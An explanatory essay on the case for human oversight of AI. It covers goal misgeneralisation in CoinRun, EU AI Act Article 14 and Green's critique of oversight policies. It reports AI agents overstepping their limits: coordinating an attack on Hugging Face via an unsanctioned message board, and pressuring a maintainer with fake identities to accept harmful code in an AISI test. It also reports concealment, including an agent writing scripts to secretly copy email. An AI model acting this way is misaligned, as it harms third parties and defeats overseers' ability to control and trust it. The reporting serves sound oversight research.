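Copies of a model can also influence each other when they act as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. The research institute METR found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Because the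 agents communicated, we can't tell from the number how many would have joined the attack independently. Whether copies misbehave independently or influence each other, an overseer who sees one misbehave should suspect the others.

### A capable system with the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new context but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage.

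Their simplest example is CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the team placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, just as "grass" and "cow" can fit the same labels.

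A success rate can hide the problem if it isn't compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But the designer has to know to vary the coin's position, and in a real task nobody may have thought of the feature that needs varying.

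The formal definition separates goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence. Let τ be the agent's path through the new environment. A policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, misgeneralises its goal if its reward there is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if an agent pursuing some reward produced it, averaged over many possible rewards, and p_dev(τ) is the probability if a mechanism with no goal produced it, averaged over many such mechanisms. An agent that dodges every enemy on its way past the coin fits the definition. An agent that runs into a wall and stays there also has a low reward, but its path doesn't suggest that it has a goal.

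Accuracy tests on images can't show whether a system lacks an ability or has learned a different rule. A classifier gives one answer per picture and takes no further action, so a wrong label could mean either. Langosco and colleagues note that the two are hard to separate in such systems. Even an agent that recognises coins in every photograph could run past them in the game. A capable agent with the wrong goal can also do more damage than a classifier that mislabels a picture.

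This reason for oversight would still hold if models saw as well as people. Anyone who knows the aim of the game can see that the agent has missed the coin, even if her eyesight is no better than the agent's. Failures are harder to spot when the result is less visible, for example when someone has to check whether a long piece of software does only what its users asked for. Langosco and colleagues also warn that very capable systems with wrong goals might deceive their operators or resist being shut down, but they could not test this with their small game-playing agents.

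### Agents that exceeded their authority

The clearest official account of agents acting outside their limits is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

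In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way, and it is unclear when they treated the situation as real. The ten runs don't give a reliable rate, because most of the activity came from one agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. According to AISI, the agents did these things to complete the task it had set. That makes the incident different from CoinRun, because the agents had the intended goal but didn't stay within limits that people would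 have taken for granted.

The maintainer was in the loop, because the code could not enter the project without their approval. AISI's staff, by contrast, could stop the agents and did so within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier and the staff had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI warns that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and the margin was narrow.

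There is also some evidence from ordinary use. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see to what they can* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems and found 698 incidents in which a system acted against its user's intentions or concealed what it had done. People are more likely to share a conversation when something odd has happened, so the count doesn't show how common such incidents are. ITWeb adds that the overall number has since levelled off, while severe incidents have become more frequent.

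Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a newer case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. One of the company's agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thinks training meant to help models resist malicious instructions may have caused this, but isn't sure. If so, this case is closer to goal misgeneralisation than the British one, because training for one purpose would have produced unwanted behaviour in another context.

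### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions or medical devices. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
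- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

These measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and how it is used. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where this requirement is considered disproportionate under the law.

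The 2026 amendment kept this wording but delayed its application. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a stricter rule applies to public authorities. A mammography program on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the article for years.

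The stated aim of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This doesn't depend on people being more accurate than machines, and the article's mention of automation bias is an acknowledgement that human judgement can fail. But the power to override an output is useful only if people sometimes recognise a wrong one. The rule on biometric matches depends most on this ability, because it has a purpose only if two people can spot a false match. Stopping a system that is plainly malfunctioning takes much less of it.

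The clause on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because it requires providers to help people stay aware of the problem, and a radiologist can be aware of it and still accept a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard this duty is to enforce. They argue that because the Act concentrates on providers, it does too little about how design and working conditions cause the bias.

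### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green argues that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people mostly can't provide. Because the policies make a flawed system look safe, an agency can adopt it without fixing the flaws. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

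In the calculation above, the person corrects 23% of the model's errors on novel cases. If her employer holds her responsible for all of them, she takes the blame for the other 77%, including some she was never shown. The people who chose the model and set her workload had far more influence than she did over how many errors went uncorrected.

Green also sees a loophole in rules that cover only fully automated decisions, since an agency can escape them by adding a person who does very little. The AI Act may partly close this loophole. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a recruitment system can still be high-risk if a human formally makes the final decision, because the classification depends on how much the system influences that decision.

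One reply to Green is that his evidence concerns particular arrangements, and others work better. People with AI usually do better than people alone, though they rarely beat whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. The maintainer in AISI's incident did stop the harmful code, but was free to reject it, had no suggested answer to approve, and was not working through a queue of hundreds of correct decisions. Many of the overseers Green has in mind have none of these advantages. His objection therefore seems right about human review that an agency adds to a finished system without testing it, but less convincing about human oversight in general.

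Another reply is to make regulators test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily check for the effective oversight that Article 14 demands. Green similarly wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval through a democratic review before they start.

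A hospital could collect such evidence by taking old mammograms in which the software missed a cancer, slipping them into its radiologists' normal workload, and counting how many of the cancers they catch. This would measure the radiologists' accuracy when they can see the software's answer and are under real time pressure. It would help less with a new scanner, because the hospital would not yet have any scans from it with known missed cancers.
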